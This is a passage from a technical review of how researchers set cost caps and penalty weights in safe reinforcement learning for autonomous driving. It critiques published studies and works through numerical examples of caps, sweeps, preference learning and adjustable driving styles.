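On the Waymo scenes, TRPO with PID control had by far the lowest cost of the five algorithms, but it also reached its destination least often and left the road most often. Its cost may be low partly because its trips were cut short. For all five algorithms, the success and road-departure rates add up to roughly 100 percent, which suggests that leaving the road usually ended the trip. A car that leaves the road early then has less time to accumulate cost from crashes. Dividing cost by the share of the route completed narrows the gap, but TRPO with PID control is still lowest,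 at 1.95 against 2.70 for CPO. Over-conservatism is a less likely explanation, since a cautious car would hardly leave the road on a third of its trips.

These results don't isolate the effect of a cap, because the researchers did not vary it. The paper defines a cap but does not state its value. On the Waymo scenes, all five policies met the cap if it was above 2.61 and broke it if it was below 1.15. If they all met it, the differences in cost are by-products of how each algorithm learns. Two policies can also meet the same cap but have very different success rates because one algorithm has learned to drive better. On the nuPlan scenes, OnCRPO had both the lowest cost and the highest success rate, so the apparent conflict between safety and success depends on the dataset.

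The recorded human drivers' cost is a useful check on any proposed cap. On these Waymo scenes, it would exceed a cap of 0.1 on the total cost per trip. It is unlikely that 2 percent of the drivers really drove off the road, however. Some of the cost probably comes from errors in the recorded maps and positions, or from simulated traffic that reacted differently from the original traffic.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya also trained a second network to predict how many steps remained before the next violation, up to 60, and gave this prediction to the policy. The effect was as large as many of the differences between algorithms. With P3O on the Waymo scenes, the cost fell from 1.96 to 1.25 and the success rate rose from 89 to 93 percent. With TRPO and PID control on the same scenes, the success rate rose from 67 to 92 percent, while the cost rose only from 1.15 to 1.22. On the nuPlan scenes, the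 prediction raised the success rate of TRPO with PID control from 52 to 71 percent but doubled its cost, from 2.49 to 5.17.

### A threshold that training could hardly use

Schmidt and colleagues compared their algorithm, SafeDQN, with several others in six simulated traffic scenarios, with four training runs each. They set SafeDQN's threshold to 0.001 crashes per trip in all six. Its reported crash rate was 0 percent in five scenarios and 18 percent in the sixth, a stretch of highway. It did not crash on the highway merge, but its average return there was 5. Reaching the destination alone is worth 100 points, so the car probably seldom completed the merge. With the same threshold, the policy was not safe enough on one road and too cautious on another.

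The threshold may have had little effect on either result. In SafeDQN, λ starts at 100, has a step size of 1 and changes every 2,000 steps, or about 1,000 times in a full run. Each update can lower λ by at most the threshold, so λ can fall by no more than 1 over the run. With the same crashes, a threshold of 0.01 would have left λ at most 9 points lower at the end. In effect, the algorithm used a penalty of about 100 that could rise after crashes but could hardly fall. The other constrained algorithm, RCPO+, had a threshold of 0.01, so the study compares the two algorithms under different limits.

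The reported crash rates of 0 percent are also weaker evidence of safety than they appear. Schmidt and colleagues tested each policy on 100 trips at regular points in training, kept the tests whose crash rates were in the lowest tenth for that run, and reported the one with the highest return. Suppose a policy crashes on 2 percent of trips throughout training, which is twenty times the threshold. About 13 percent of its tests would contain no crashes by chance, so the lowest tenth would consist entirely of zeros and the reported crash rate would be 0 percent.

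### When the traffic changes

Kamran, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Perspective on Safe Automated Driving for Different Traffic Dynamics*, varied the traffic instead of the cap. They also used a merging task, and changed how likely other drivers were to cooperate (low or high) and how they cooperated. They found that a reward designed for safety and progress in one kind of traffic may not produce the best behaviour in another. Algorithms with a separate cost and a constraint stayed safe and efficient without retuning.

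The invented junction from earlier shows why this can happen. With a penalty weight of 1,500 seconds per crash, the best policy is A, which takes 12 seconds and crashes on 0.1 percent of trips. Suppose less cooperative drivers double every crossing time. A now takes 8 seconds longer than the bolder policy B, instead of 4, so A is the better choice only at weights above 2,000. At the original weight of 1,500, B becomes the best policy and the crash rate rises to 0.5 percent. Under a cap of 0.3 percent, the crash rate would stay at 0.3 percent and the average time would double from 10 to 20 seconds.

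Whether that is better depends on whether the designer wants to hold the crash rate or the penalty per crash constant. A designer who believes that a crash is as bad as 1,500 seconds of waiting should accept more crashes when caution requires more waiting. Few people would defend that in public, which may be the best practical argument for the cap.

In this example, the developer trains a new policy for the new traffic. A finished policy does not adapt by itself, whether it was trained with a cap or a weight. Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested their Waymo-trained policies on nuPlan scenes without further training. The cost of TRPO with PID control rose from 1.15 to 9.70, while that of CPO hardly changed, from 2.00 to 2.13. CPO's cost did rise, from about 2 to more than 10, when they added a fairly small amount of random noise to the simulated laser readings. A policy that meets a cap in its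 training simulator can therefore exceed it several times over in slightly different conditions.

### Too few crashes and too many units

Most of these studies record too few crashes to compare settings. *Adaptive Constraint Regulation for Human Preference-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning of On-Ramp Merging* reports 70 percent fewer collisions than an algorithm with no cap. The dense-traffic results of Li and colleagues give the same percentage, which represents one crash instead of four, in 400 trips with each policy. If the two policies were equally safe, a split at least that uneven would occur about 38 percent of the time. A tester would need about 2,000 trips with each policy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between crash rates of 1 percent and 0.3 percent. Running that many takes little computation in a simple simulator, and Bouton and colleagues ran five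 times as many. Their shielded car had no crashes in 10,000 trips, but that result is still compatible with a rate of 3 in 10,000, three times what their limit allows.

Each training run produces a different policy, so more test trips do not make up for too few runs. With two to five seeds per setting, one unlucky run can decide which cap looks best. Li and colleagues' choice of 0.01 over 0.05 or 0.001 rests on five seeds, one merging layout and one algorithm.

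The limits are also hard to compare across studies, so the table converts each into the crash rate it would allow if only crashes added to the cost and later costs were not discounted.

| Study | Limit | Crashes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 0.02 collisions per trip | 1 in 50 trips |
| Li and colleagues, best of four caps | 0.01, with an assumed cost of 2 per crash | 1 in 200 merges |
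| Schmidt and colleagues | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 trips |
| Bouton and colleagues | 99.99% probability of a safe turn | 1 in 10,000 turns |

The limits differ by a factor of 200, and the trips range from laps of a miniature track to single turns at a junction. A designer cannot reuse Li and colleagues' value of 0.01 on another task without also copying their cost function, discounting, trip length and shield.

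All the measured results come from simulators. Gao and colleagues also ran their policy on a real miniature car on three small courses and describe its driving as smooth, but they report no crash counts or lane deviations for those runs. The simulated drivers are simple. In Bouton and colleagues' junction, the other car follows a few fixed rules with some random acceleration, and the pedestrian walks at about 1 metre per second. How much a tighter cap reduces progress depends partly on whether other drivers make room, and none of these experiments measured that with real drivers.

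## How researchers pick the values

Most researchers either copy caps and weights from a benchmark or adjust them by hand until the car drives the way they want. Search algorithms, language models and data from human drivers can help, but someone still has to decide what counts as a good result.

### Copying a cap

*Safety Modulation* (2025), a study of simulated robots, sets its cap at 25 and cites the recommendation of Ray and colleagues, who created the benchmark. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* uses the same cap for a simulated racing car. A shared cap lets readers compare algorithms, but 25 may not be a sensible limit for a driving task with a different cost function or trip length.

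Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, use caps of 5 for robots that must keep to a speed limit, 20 for reaching a goal, 35 for pushing an object, 40 for pressing buttons and 0.1 for two highway tasks. They scale the robot caps to task difficulty and describe this as standard practice. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, also uses the safety limit to adjust difficulty. This makes sense for a benchmark, because researchers learn little about which algorithm is best if every algorithm meets the cap. For a real car, the same rule would permit more crashes at more difficult junctions.

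Some recent driving papers give reasons for their values. Li, Yuan and colleagues tested four caps for their ramp merge, and *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* explains that it uses equal costs because unequal ones would create a loophole. But these reasons concern how well the car learns rather than how much harm is acceptable.

Other papers explain why they include each term but not how they set its weight. *LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a highway policy with a reward of −2 for a crash and 0.4 for a lane change, before rescaling. Five lane changes offset one crash, unless the car changes lanes so often that the reward turns negative. The discount factor is 0.8, so a crash ten decisions ahead counts about 11% as much as one now. The relevant section explains why the reward includes overtaking, lane changes and time to collision,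 but not why the crash penalty is 2. The paper describes the weights of the separate motion planner only as "carefully tuned". The car completed 84% of its trips in dense traffic, far more than the alternatives, so the values may suit the simulator well, but this doesn't show that they reasonably represent how bad a crash is.

Abouelazm and colleagues write that a hand-set crash penalty is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of every other term in the reward. They also found no industry standard that defines safety in a form a reward function could use.

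### Trial and error

Researchers who don't copy values usually train a policy, watch it drive, change the values and train again. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues worked this way, revising the weights or terms of a weighted sum.

Knox and colleagues object that tuning the reward by eye changes the problem to suit the solution. The reward is supposed to define the good driving that the algorithm then has to find. A designer can confuse these roles when a heavy crash penalty keeps the car from moving, as in the left-turn experiment of Bouton and colleagues. Tuning by eye, the designer would lower the penalty, which makes training easier by treating crashes as less serious.

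Tuning can also overfit a weight to one algorithm in one simulator, so that it works badly elsewhere. The length of training matters too. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually test candidate rewards in short runs and then train for longer with the one they choose. The extra training gives the policy more time to exploit any flaw in the reward. Tuning also biases comparisons between algorithms, because the reward suits whichever algorithm the designer used while tuning it.

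They accept trial and error in two cases. Designers may tune shaping rewards, which are temporary aids to learning, if they keep them separate from the true reward. They may also revise the true reward when the car's behaviour changes their understanding of the task. For example, a designer who watches a car squeeze past a cyclist may realise that near misses should count even when nobody is hurt, and add a penalty for them. Cutting the crash penalty because the car refuses to move is not acceptable, since it doesn't correct the definition of good driving.

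Watching the car exposes loopholes that nobody thought of. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the published driving rewards and suggest that tuning had already removed them. But a designer who watches 50 trips will probably not see a crash that happens once in 1,000 trips.

A designer can test part of a reward without training anything. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric that compares how a person and a reward function rank the same sets of trips. At the invented junction, suppose a person ranks four policies A, B, C, D, from best to worst. With a weight of 900 seconds per crash, the reward function ranks B above A, so one of the six pairs doesn't match the person's ranking. With a weight of 1,100, all six match. According to the paper, the result is unreliable if people's stated preferences differ from their real ones. Comparing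 rankings also leaves a wide range of possible weights, since any weight from just above 1,000 to about 2,700 gives the same order.

### A sweep with a rule fixed in advance

A more systematic designer trains policies at several caps, measures progress and harm for each, and discards any cap that another beats on both. The designer then chooses among the rest using a rule they wrote down before seeing the results. The table shows invented results for the junction, with 10,000 test trips per cap spread over several training runs.

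| Cap on crashes | Crashes in 10,000 trips | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 48 | 8.0 s |
| 0.3% | 29 | 10.1 s |
| 0.2% | 31 | 11.0 s |
| 0.1% | 12 | 11.8 s |
| 0.05% | 6 | 36 s |

The designer can rule out the 0.2% cap because the 0.3% cap gave faster trips and fewer crashes, though the small difference in crashes could be chance, so a careful designer would test both again. If the rule is to take the fastest setting with a measured crash rate below 0.3%, the designer chooses the 0.3% cap. But that cap's 29 crashes in 10,000 trips are compatible with a true rate of almost 0.4%. If the rule requires 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%, the designer chooses the 0.1% cap, which adds 1.7 seconds to each trip. Both rules are defensible, but a designer who picks the rule after seeing the table can justify either cap.

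The designer should repeat the sweep after changing the algorithm, because the effect of a cap can depend on the algorithm, as it did in *OmniPiano*. Each setting also needs enough training runs. In the racing experiments of *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, PPO with a multiplier kept its average cost within the cap in both runs, a version with added vision–language signals in three of five, and PID control in one of three. The paper does not treat these results as a ranking of safety, because there were few runs and cost rose with the distance travelled.

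### Bayesian optimisation and lucky settings

Sweeps require many training runs when several numbers vary together. Five values for each of four weights make 625 combinations, or 3,125 runs with five seeds each. Bayesian optimisation aims to find a good combination in far fewer runs. After each run, it updates a statistical model that predicts the result of every untested setting and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then tests a setting whose predicted result is good or highly uncertain. Evolutionary search, as in AutoCost, instead keeps the best candidates and varies them at random.

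Any such search can favor a setting that was only lucky in testing. Suppose 20 settings all have a true crash rate of 0.3% per trip, and the designer tests each on 1,000 trips. Each setting has about a 5% chance of finishing without a crash, so the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 64%. The designer would then choose a setting with zero recorded crashes that is no safer than the others. Trying more settings makes this more likely.

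Bayesian optimisation can make the problem worse if its model treats zero crashes as a precise measurement, because it then uses its remaining runs near the lucky setting. A model designed for counts would avoid this mistake. The designer can also search with near misses, which are more common, and use crashes only to check the best few settings. This works only if settings with fewer near misses also have fewer crashes, which is not always true.

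Whatever search method they use, researchers need to test the chosen values on trips that played no part in the search. In robotics, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tried 24 versions of an automated method for designing rewards on four robot-arm tasks. It then compared the best version with earlier methods on 21 tasks and checked that this version's ranking held when every task used during development was left out. For a driving policy, researchers can do the same by keeping some roads and traffic patterns out of the search.

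### Language models that write rewards

Language models can now run the whole trial-and-error loop. In the systems that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares, a model reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions as code. The system trains a policy with each function, scores the policies, and returns the results to the model, which then tries again. In one round on a button-pressing task, policies trained with eight proposed reward functions had success rates from 0 to 89%.

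Most of these rewards are weighted sums. Later rounds mainly adjust the weights, which may be why extra rounds had diminishing returns. The researchers tested 30 refinements to the loop, and only four clearly helped. One was giving the model a summary of the feedback.

The experiments used simulated robots rather than cars, but they show what can go wrong when a program tunes a reward to a score. Nine of the 67 policies trained to walk or crawl reached at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch while pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain, because the score did not account for that force. A language model that tunes a car's reward to a score for reaching its destination without crashing could likewise produce a car that terrifies cyclists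 by passing too close, unless the score also counts close passes.

### From a spoken request to a set of weights

*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) describes a system that lets the passenger influence the cost weights of a motion planner, which has no trained policy. During a trip, the planner repeatedly samples possible steering and acceleration sequences, predicts where each would lead, and combines them so that those with the lowest cost count most. Changing a weight therefore changes the car's behaviour immediately, whereas a reinforcement learning policy would normally have to be retrained.

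The passenger says something like "I'm feeling dizzy", and the language model GPT-4o-mini returns a target speed and six weights, for speed, acceleration, steering angle, steering rate, distance from the lane centre and collision risk. The prompt specifies whole-number weights from 0 to 10, although the paper's formula allows only 1 to 10. A weight of zero would remove its term from the cost. The program divides each weight by the average of the six, so doubling all six has no effect. It then multiplies the result by a value that an expert set by hand.

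Before the weights take effect, the model generates a plain-language explanation, and the passenger can accept or correct the change. As a safeguard, any sampled path with a collision probability above 5% receives a very large penalty, which the passenger cannot switch off.

The researchers tested eight requests in a simulated merge based on a nuPlan scene. For "I'm feeling dizzy", the model set the weights on speed and collision risk to 5 each. For "We are very late, please be quick", it set them to 9 and 5, so collision risk counted about half as much relative to speed. It also raised the target speed from 10 to 20 metres per second. The passenger did not mention accepting more risk, but in a weighted sum, giving speed more weight reduces the relative importance of collision risk.

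The car's behaviour changed much less than the weights because the surrounding traffic limited its speed. The merge took 10.2 seconds for the dizzy passenger and 10.0 seconds for the late one. The ride also did not always match the request. Average acceleration was 0.25 metres per second squared for the dizzy passenger and 0.22 after the same passenger asked the car to drive normally. With "Be conservative", it was 0.28, the same as for the late passenger.

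In a further test, at a ramp with an uncooperative driver, the researchers wrongly described the car to the model as already safely merged and at no immediate risk of collision. The model set the collision-risk weight to 5, and the car crashed during the merge. With a cautious description, the model set the weight to 8, and the car kept a safe distance but was slow to pick up speed afterwards. Using the cautious weights before the merge and the faster ones after it worked best. A weight of 5 had caused no reported crash in the other merge, so a weight that is safe in one scene may not be safe in another.

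### Learning from human drivers

A designer can try to infer the weights from how people drive instead of asking them for numbers. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for weights under which the recorded driving would score at least as well as the alternatives. If drivers at the invented junction always choose policy A, their weight on a crash must be between 1,000 and 48,000 seconds. That rules out B and C, but the highest weight that fits is still 48 times the lowest.

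Inverse constraint learning keeps the reward fixed and looks for limits that explain why people pass up some of it. If drivers in a hurry never pull into gaps shorter than three seconds, the program may infer that such gaps are off limits.

Both methods have trouble because recorded driving contains very few crashes. Researchers can learn from the recordings how close drivers come to danger, but little about how they would trade a minor crash against a serious one. A program may also mistake something drivers rarely need to do for something they avoid. For example, drivers hardly ever swerve onto an empty verge in recordings, so the program may forbid it even when the only alternative is to hit someone. People also often drive too fast or too close, so a limit that matches their behaviour may not be acceptable.

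Designers therefore often set some limits themselves. *DRIVE* (2025), a system that infers driving rules, combines softer rules with a collision penalty and fixed limits of 13.89 metres per second (50 km/h) on speed and 5 metres per second squared on acceleration. One of its example trajectories ends at 13.68 metres per second with acceleration at the limit of 5.00. Few drivers accelerate that hard in ordinary traffic. If a limit is meant only for emergencies, the designer has to penalise reaching it at other times.

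Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving*, also want to avoid fixed limits, which they say can make a car too conservative. They base their approach on the idea that drivers plan further ahead when the road feels safe. A simulated driver learns how far ahead to plan, and the program converts short planning times into high risk scores, which it uses to adjust the car's safety limits. But the simulated driver is trained with reinforcement learning, so the risk scores depend partly on the reward used to train it.

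### Learning a limit from comparisons

People can also judge trips that they did not drive. In the method of Li, Ruan and Geng, the training data record which of two trips is preferable and whether each is safe. A network learns a cost for every action so that the preferred trip has the lower total. It estimates the probability that trip 1 is preferable to trip 2 as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(C₁ − C₂))

where C₁ and C₂ are the learned total costs. The network also learns to put safe trips below zero and unsafe ones above it, so zero becomes the cap.

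A network can rank and label every trip correctly and still make an unsafe policy appear to meet its cap. Suppose nine trips have a true cost of 1 and a tenth has a cost of 50. The average is 5.9, which exceeds a cap of 5. A network could give the nine safe trips a cost of −4 and the unsafe one a cost of 10. All ten would be ranked and labeled correctly, but the average would be −2.6, which is below the cap of zero used for the network's costs. Li, Ruan and Geng therefore train the network to give unsafe trips costs above a positive margin instead of just above zero.

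On a robot navigation task with a true cap of 20, a policy trained without the margin had an average cost of 27, and one trained with the full method had an average cost of 18.5. Their returns were almost equal. On the two highway tasks, with a true cap of 0.1, the full method had costs of 0.07 and 0.08, while the ordinary preference model exceeded the cap. But too large a margin made the robot overly cautious, so the designer has to tune the margin as well.

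These experiments assume error-free labels that depend on an existing cap, so they show that the method can recover a limit but not that it can determine what the limit should be. Real people would also struggle to label rare risks, because someone who watches one uneventful merge cannot tell whether the policy crashes once in 100 merges or once in 10,000.

### Starting with a loose cap

Once the designer has chosen a final cap, training can begin with a looser one. *Safety Modulation* starts at twice the final cap and tightens it in equal steps over 50 rounds of training:

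cap in round e = d × (2 − e/50)

With d = 25, the cap falls from 50 to 25 over the first 1.5 million of 10 million training steps, so that the robot can explore while its cost predictions are still poor. A fixed cap mainly slowed early learning on the easier of two navigation tasks, but on the harder one it led to much lower rewards and larger differences between runs. Each result is an average of only three runs.

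*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) tightens the agent's budget as the agent improves. The agent gets no reward for any attempt that exceeds its budget, so a strict budget can leave it with no reward to learn from early in training. The method therefore chooses the budget closest to the final one at which the agent still earns an average reward of at least 0.5, where 1 is a perfect score.

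Starting with a loose budget and tightening it during training provably helps in a simple maze where the agent turns left or right at each of H forks and only one route meets the final budget. A random agent finds that route about once in 2^H attempts, or once in 4,096 when H is 12. If the budget initially accepts half the routes, the agent can learn one turn at a time, and the number of attempts it needs grows only with the cube of H. In a test on a language model solving arithmetic problems in very few words, about 74% of answers were correct and within the limit with the adaptive budget, compared with 61% when the final limit applied throughout training. The benefit may be smaller with an ordinary cap on average cost, because a car that exceeds such a cap still earns reward.

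A gradual cap can also reduce swings in the multiplier λ, much like the moving target in ADRC. If the cap for the invented merging car falls from 5 near misses to 1 over the first nine rounds, λ peaks at 2.5 instead of 3.2, and the car is too cautious for six rounds instead of eight. However, it first meets the final cap in round 11 instead of round 6. The car still has two near misses per trip when the cap reaches 1 in round 9, so training must continue after the schedule ends.

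## Changing the trade-off after training

Training normally gives a policy a single level of caution. But a fleet operator may want more caution near a school than on a highway, a passenger may be late or carsick, and a regulator may tighten a rule after the car has gone on sale. Training a new policy for each request is slow. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) trained two small driving policies for 8 to 10 days each on one high-end graphics processor. Every new policy also needs its own crash tests.

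Researchers have tried calculating the cap from the user's preferences and the traffic. They have also trained policies that take the cap or the reward weights as input and adapt to them.

### A cap calculated from the user and the traffic

Li and colleagues set the cap for their ramp merge with fuzzy logic, a method that turns verbal rules into numbers. The user states a risk level between 0 and 100%, and the program combines it with a traffic density between 0.5 and 1 to get a cap between 0 and 0.1. These are the rules:

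| User | Low density | Medium density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Medium cap | Small cap | Small cap |
| Neutral | Large cap | Medium cap | Small cap |
| Aggressive | Large cap | Large cap | Medium cap |

(The paper's text gives an aggressive user in light traffic a small cap. That contradicts its own table and the purpose of the rules.)

In the paper's example, the risk level is 45% and the density 0.57. Each input can fit two labels at once, so the user is partly conservative and partly neutral, and the density is partly low and partly medium. A rule applies only as strongly as the weaker of its two conditions. Li and colleagues publish the resulting strengths for the three sizes of cap, and the degrees in this table reproduce them:

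| Rule | Degrees of the two conditions | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Low density, neutral user: large cap | 0.65 and 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Medium density, neutral user: medium cap | 0.35 and 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Low density, conservative user: medium cap | 0.65 and 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Medium density, conservative user: small cap | 0.35 and 0.25 | 0.25 |

Two rules call for a medium cap, and the program uses the stronger one. Each size of cap has a curve over values from 0 to 0.1. The program cuts off each curve at the strength of its rule, merges the three shapes and takes the centre of the combined area, 0.0595, as the cap.

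That is a loose cap for someone slightly cautious. If a crash adds 2 to the cost, as in the later paper from the same university, the cap allows about one crash in 34 merges. It is also six times the cap of 0.01 that worked best when Li and colleagues compared four fixed values. The rules may be unable to produce 0.01 for anyone, because the centre of an area never lies at its edge. Simple triangular curves give 0.058 for the same example, and the smallest cap they can produce is about 0.017.

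The density variable needs checking too. In the printed formula, the distance between two cars on the main road is

gap = safety distance + ρ × speed of the rear car

where ρ is the density. At 20 metres per second, raising ρ from 0.5 to 1 makes each gap 10 metres longer, so "high density" would mean emptier roads and the rules would give those roads the tightest caps. The test results suggest that the labels are right and the formula is wrong. Without a cap, the car succeeded in 94.5% of merges at high density and 99.2% at low density, and it took longer at high density. Anyone who reuses the rules should first find out which way the variable runs.

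Even with the direction of the density measure corrected, tightening the cap in heavy traffic is debatable. Avoiding a crash there already takes more waiting, so a tighter cap makes the car wait even longer for each crash it avoids, and the car is most likely to freeze where gaps are scarce. A designer might still want this if crashes in dense traffic tend to involve more vehicles, but the researchers based the rules on their own judgement rather than on data about crashes or users.

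Li and colleagues did not test the full mapping or compare policies for conservative, neutral and aggressive users. The trained policy does not take the cap as an input, so a user who raises the risk level from 45% to 60% needs a different policy, either newly trained or chosen from a stored set.

### A policy that observes the cap

Yao and colleagues avoid retraining by giving the policy the cap as an input. Simply adding the cap to the observations works poorly if training covers only a few caps, because the network has to interpolate between them. Their algorithm, CCPO (constraint-conditioned policy optimization), interpolates in a more structured way.

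CCPO splits each prediction of future reward or cost into two lists of numbers:

Q(s, a, cap) = ψ(s, a) · z(cap)

The list ψ depends only on the situation s and the action a, and z depends only on the cap. The program multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products. If z changes smoothly, what the network learned at caps of 20 and 40 also provides an estimate for 30. For any cap, the program then calculates an improved policy:

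new probability of an action ∝ old probability × exp((Q_reward − λ · Q_cost) / η)

λ is the multiplier for that cap, and η controls how far the new policy moves from the old one. Finding both is a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods solve reliably. The policy network is then trained to imitate the improved policies for many caps, including caps for which the program has collected no experience.

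The researchers trained at caps of 20, 40 and 60 and tested at 13 caps from 10 to 70. The table shows the average amount by which cost exceeded the cap at the ten caps not used in training. Cost below the cap does not offset cost above it in this average.

| Simulated robot and task | CCPO | Cap added to the observations | Blend of two fixed-cap policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | 0.8 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
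| Car, circling | 1.5 | 12.7 | 9.1 |
| Drone, circling | 0.5 | 15.0 | 7.2 |
| Drone, running | 0.3 | 10.0 | 60.4 |
| Ant, running | 3.3 | 7.8 | 0.03 |

CCPO had the smallest excess on four of the five tasks. On the drone's circling task, most of this advantage came from splitting the predictions. Without the split, the average excess over all 13 caps rose from 0.3 to 8.7. None of these tests involves driving on a road, since the "car" is another wheeled robot.

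An average excess of 3.3 is also much larger in proportion to a cap of 10 than to a cap of 70. CCPO's theoretical bound on the excess assumes that z is roughly a polynomial function of the cap, and a trade-off with a sharp bend fits that assumption badly. At the invented junction, the best average time is 36 seconds under a cap of 0.05% and 10 seconds under a cap of 0.3%. A straight line between those two points gives 31 seconds at 0.1%, but the true figure is 12 seconds.

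The blend in the last column combines the outputs of the policies trained at the two nearest caps. This can fail because an action halfway between braking and pulling out may be worse than either. Choosing one of the two policies at random before each trip, as at the junction, would avoid the problem, although two passengers with the same setting might get noticeably different rides.

### A cost budget that counts down

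*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the main driving test of a policy that takes a cap as input. Its algorithm, RCDT, learns from recorded trips instead of trial and error. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, predicts the next action from recent history and two targets, the reward still to be earned and the cost still allowed. After each step, the program subtracts that step's reward and cost from the targets. With a cap of 10, a car that has incurred a cost of 4 has 6 left.

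The simplest version, CDT, only imitates the recordings. It learns which actions came before a given total reward and cost, so it treats the cap as a target to hit rather than a limit to stay below. A car that nears its destination with its cost budget unused may then imitate drivers who were about to have an accident. RCDT counters this by giving more weight to recorded trips with high reward and low cost, favouring actions with high predicted reward, and penalising predicted cost with a multiplier. The multiplier depends on a reference level fixed for each dataset, but the user can still change the cap after training.

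Requests that are rare in the recordings remain a problem. Bai and colleagues prove a bound on the mismatch between target and outcome that is proportional to

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

where α is the share of recorded trips that match both targets, ε is the chance of an unpredictable event at each step, and H is the number of steps. If the share of matching trips falls from 10% to 1%, the bound grows 8.5 times. It is too loose to guarantee safety in traffic. With one surprise per 1,000 steps, a 500-step trip and a 10% share, the expression equals 3,000, while the caps in the driving tests are 10, 20 and 40. As printed, the inequality for cost also limits only how far the cost can fall below the target, which is the harmless direction.

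The driving tests used nine sets of MetaDrive recordings, covering easy, medium and hard roads at three levels of traffic. Bai and colleagues trained one policy per set and tested it at all three caps. RCDT's cost averaged 0.71 times the cap overall and was below the cap on average in every set. Its reward averaged 0.69 on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest rewards in the recordings. CDT averaged a cost of 0.95 times the cap and a reward of 0.40, and it exceeded the cap in two sets. TraC, which needs a separate policy for each cap, had a lower cost than RCDT, at 0.54 times the cap, but also a lower reward, at 0.53. Making RCDT's policy adjustable therefore did not obviously reduce its performance.

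However, these scores are averaged over the three caps, so they cannot show whether the car responds to the setting. A policy that ignored the cap and always had a cost of 15 would score 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. Its average of 0.875 would count as safe, even though its cost exceeds the strictest cap by 50%. A buyer of such a car would need to know the policy's cost at each setting.

### A policy that observes the reward weights

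A policy can also take the penalty weights as inputs. GigaFlow made this approach prominent in 2025. It trains by self-play, in which one network drives all the simulated cars and learns from their encounters. At the start of each episode, every car receives its own random weights for crashes, comfort and other terms. The network observes these weights, which also determine its reward, so it learns many driving styles at once. After training, the operator selects a style by setting the weights.

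Randomizing the weights also puts both careful and reckless drivers on the simulated roads, which helps make the policy robust. According to *SHRED* (2026), GigaFlow's single policy also controls pedestrians and cyclists, but they move by the same equations as cars. *SHRED* gives each type of road user its own dynamics, rewards and goals. *TerraZero* (2026) reports that GigaFlow used only synthetic maps. Rowe and colleagues train a policy with random weights and use it to teach a second network that drives from camera images.

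Sisask and colleagues worked towards reproducing GigaFlow on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to deploy their policy. Each car earns 0.25 for reaching a waypoint, and a collision subtracts

C × (1 + 0.1 × speed in metres per second)

where C is a random number between 0 and 1. At 50 km/h, a collision subtracts 2.4 points from a car with C = 1 but only 0.24 from a car with C = 0.1. Waypoints lie about five seconds apart, so the second car loses about as much from a crash as from a five-second delay. A crash ends the trip only if C is at least 0.5, so a small change in C near 0.5 greatly changes what a crash costs.

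Cars with different values of C did behave differently. Late in training, 49% of collisions involved a car with C below 0.1, although only about 19% of random pairs include such a car. Pairs with one of these cars therefore crashed roughly four times as often as pairs without one. The other car's C made little difference, so a careful driver could do little to prevent crashes with a reckless one.

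Changing a weight can have no visible effect over much of its range. Cars with a low penalty weight for hitting the road border hit it more often, but above a weight of 0.25 the rate was flat. If a manufacturer turned this weight into a dial, three quarters of the dial's range would make no difference to how often the car hit the border.

A dial also cannot correct a hazard that the reward leaves out. The researchers tested their policy with every weight at its maximum and inspected 110 red-light violations. In about 16% of them, the car had used the oncoming lane to get around the line where the penalty applies. The car stopped in 39% of 64 scenes with a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk. The reward has no term for giving way to pedestrians, so a passenger has no dial to make the car do so more often.

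### Normal, halfway and aggressive

*CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much safety a bolder setting gives up, using the 1,000 difficult scenes from Distelzweig and colleagues, each with eight kinds of traffic. The test changed only the weights given to a policy that had been trained by self-play with random weights. From the normal to the aggressive setting, the policy's score rose from 58.5 to 69.9 points and its rate of at-fault collisions from 3.75% to 4.38%, or about 50 more at-fault collisions in 8,000 trips.

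This score counts a timeout the same as a crash, so it favors bolder driving. At the normal setting, the policy timed out in 23% of episodes. Each episode lasts only 9.1 seconds and the goal comes from a recorded drive, so a car can fail by waiting a few seconds longer than the recorded driver, a delay that a passenger might not mind.

CounterPlay uses the adjustable weights to correct such failures:

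1. After a failed trip, the program returns to an earlier moment at which the policy still predicted a good outcome.
2. It replays the scene from there with five styles, from cautious to aggressive.
3. It keeps a retry only if the car reaches its goal safely and no other vehicle crashes or leaves the road that did not do so before, or does so earlier.
4. It repeats the successful retry with fresh random choices, and if the retry succeeds again, the policy learns to drive that way at the normal setting.

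The table compares the results with those from continuing ordinary self-play for the same number of steps. Each cell gives the score and the at-fault collision rate.

| Setting | Original policy | More self-play | CounterPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 58.5, 3.75% | 58.7, 2.17% | 66.6, 2.57% |
| Halfway | 64.2, 4.03% | 64.7, 2.75% | 73.6, 1.79% |
| Aggressive | 69.9, 4.38% | 69.5, 3.12% | 73.6, 1.92% |

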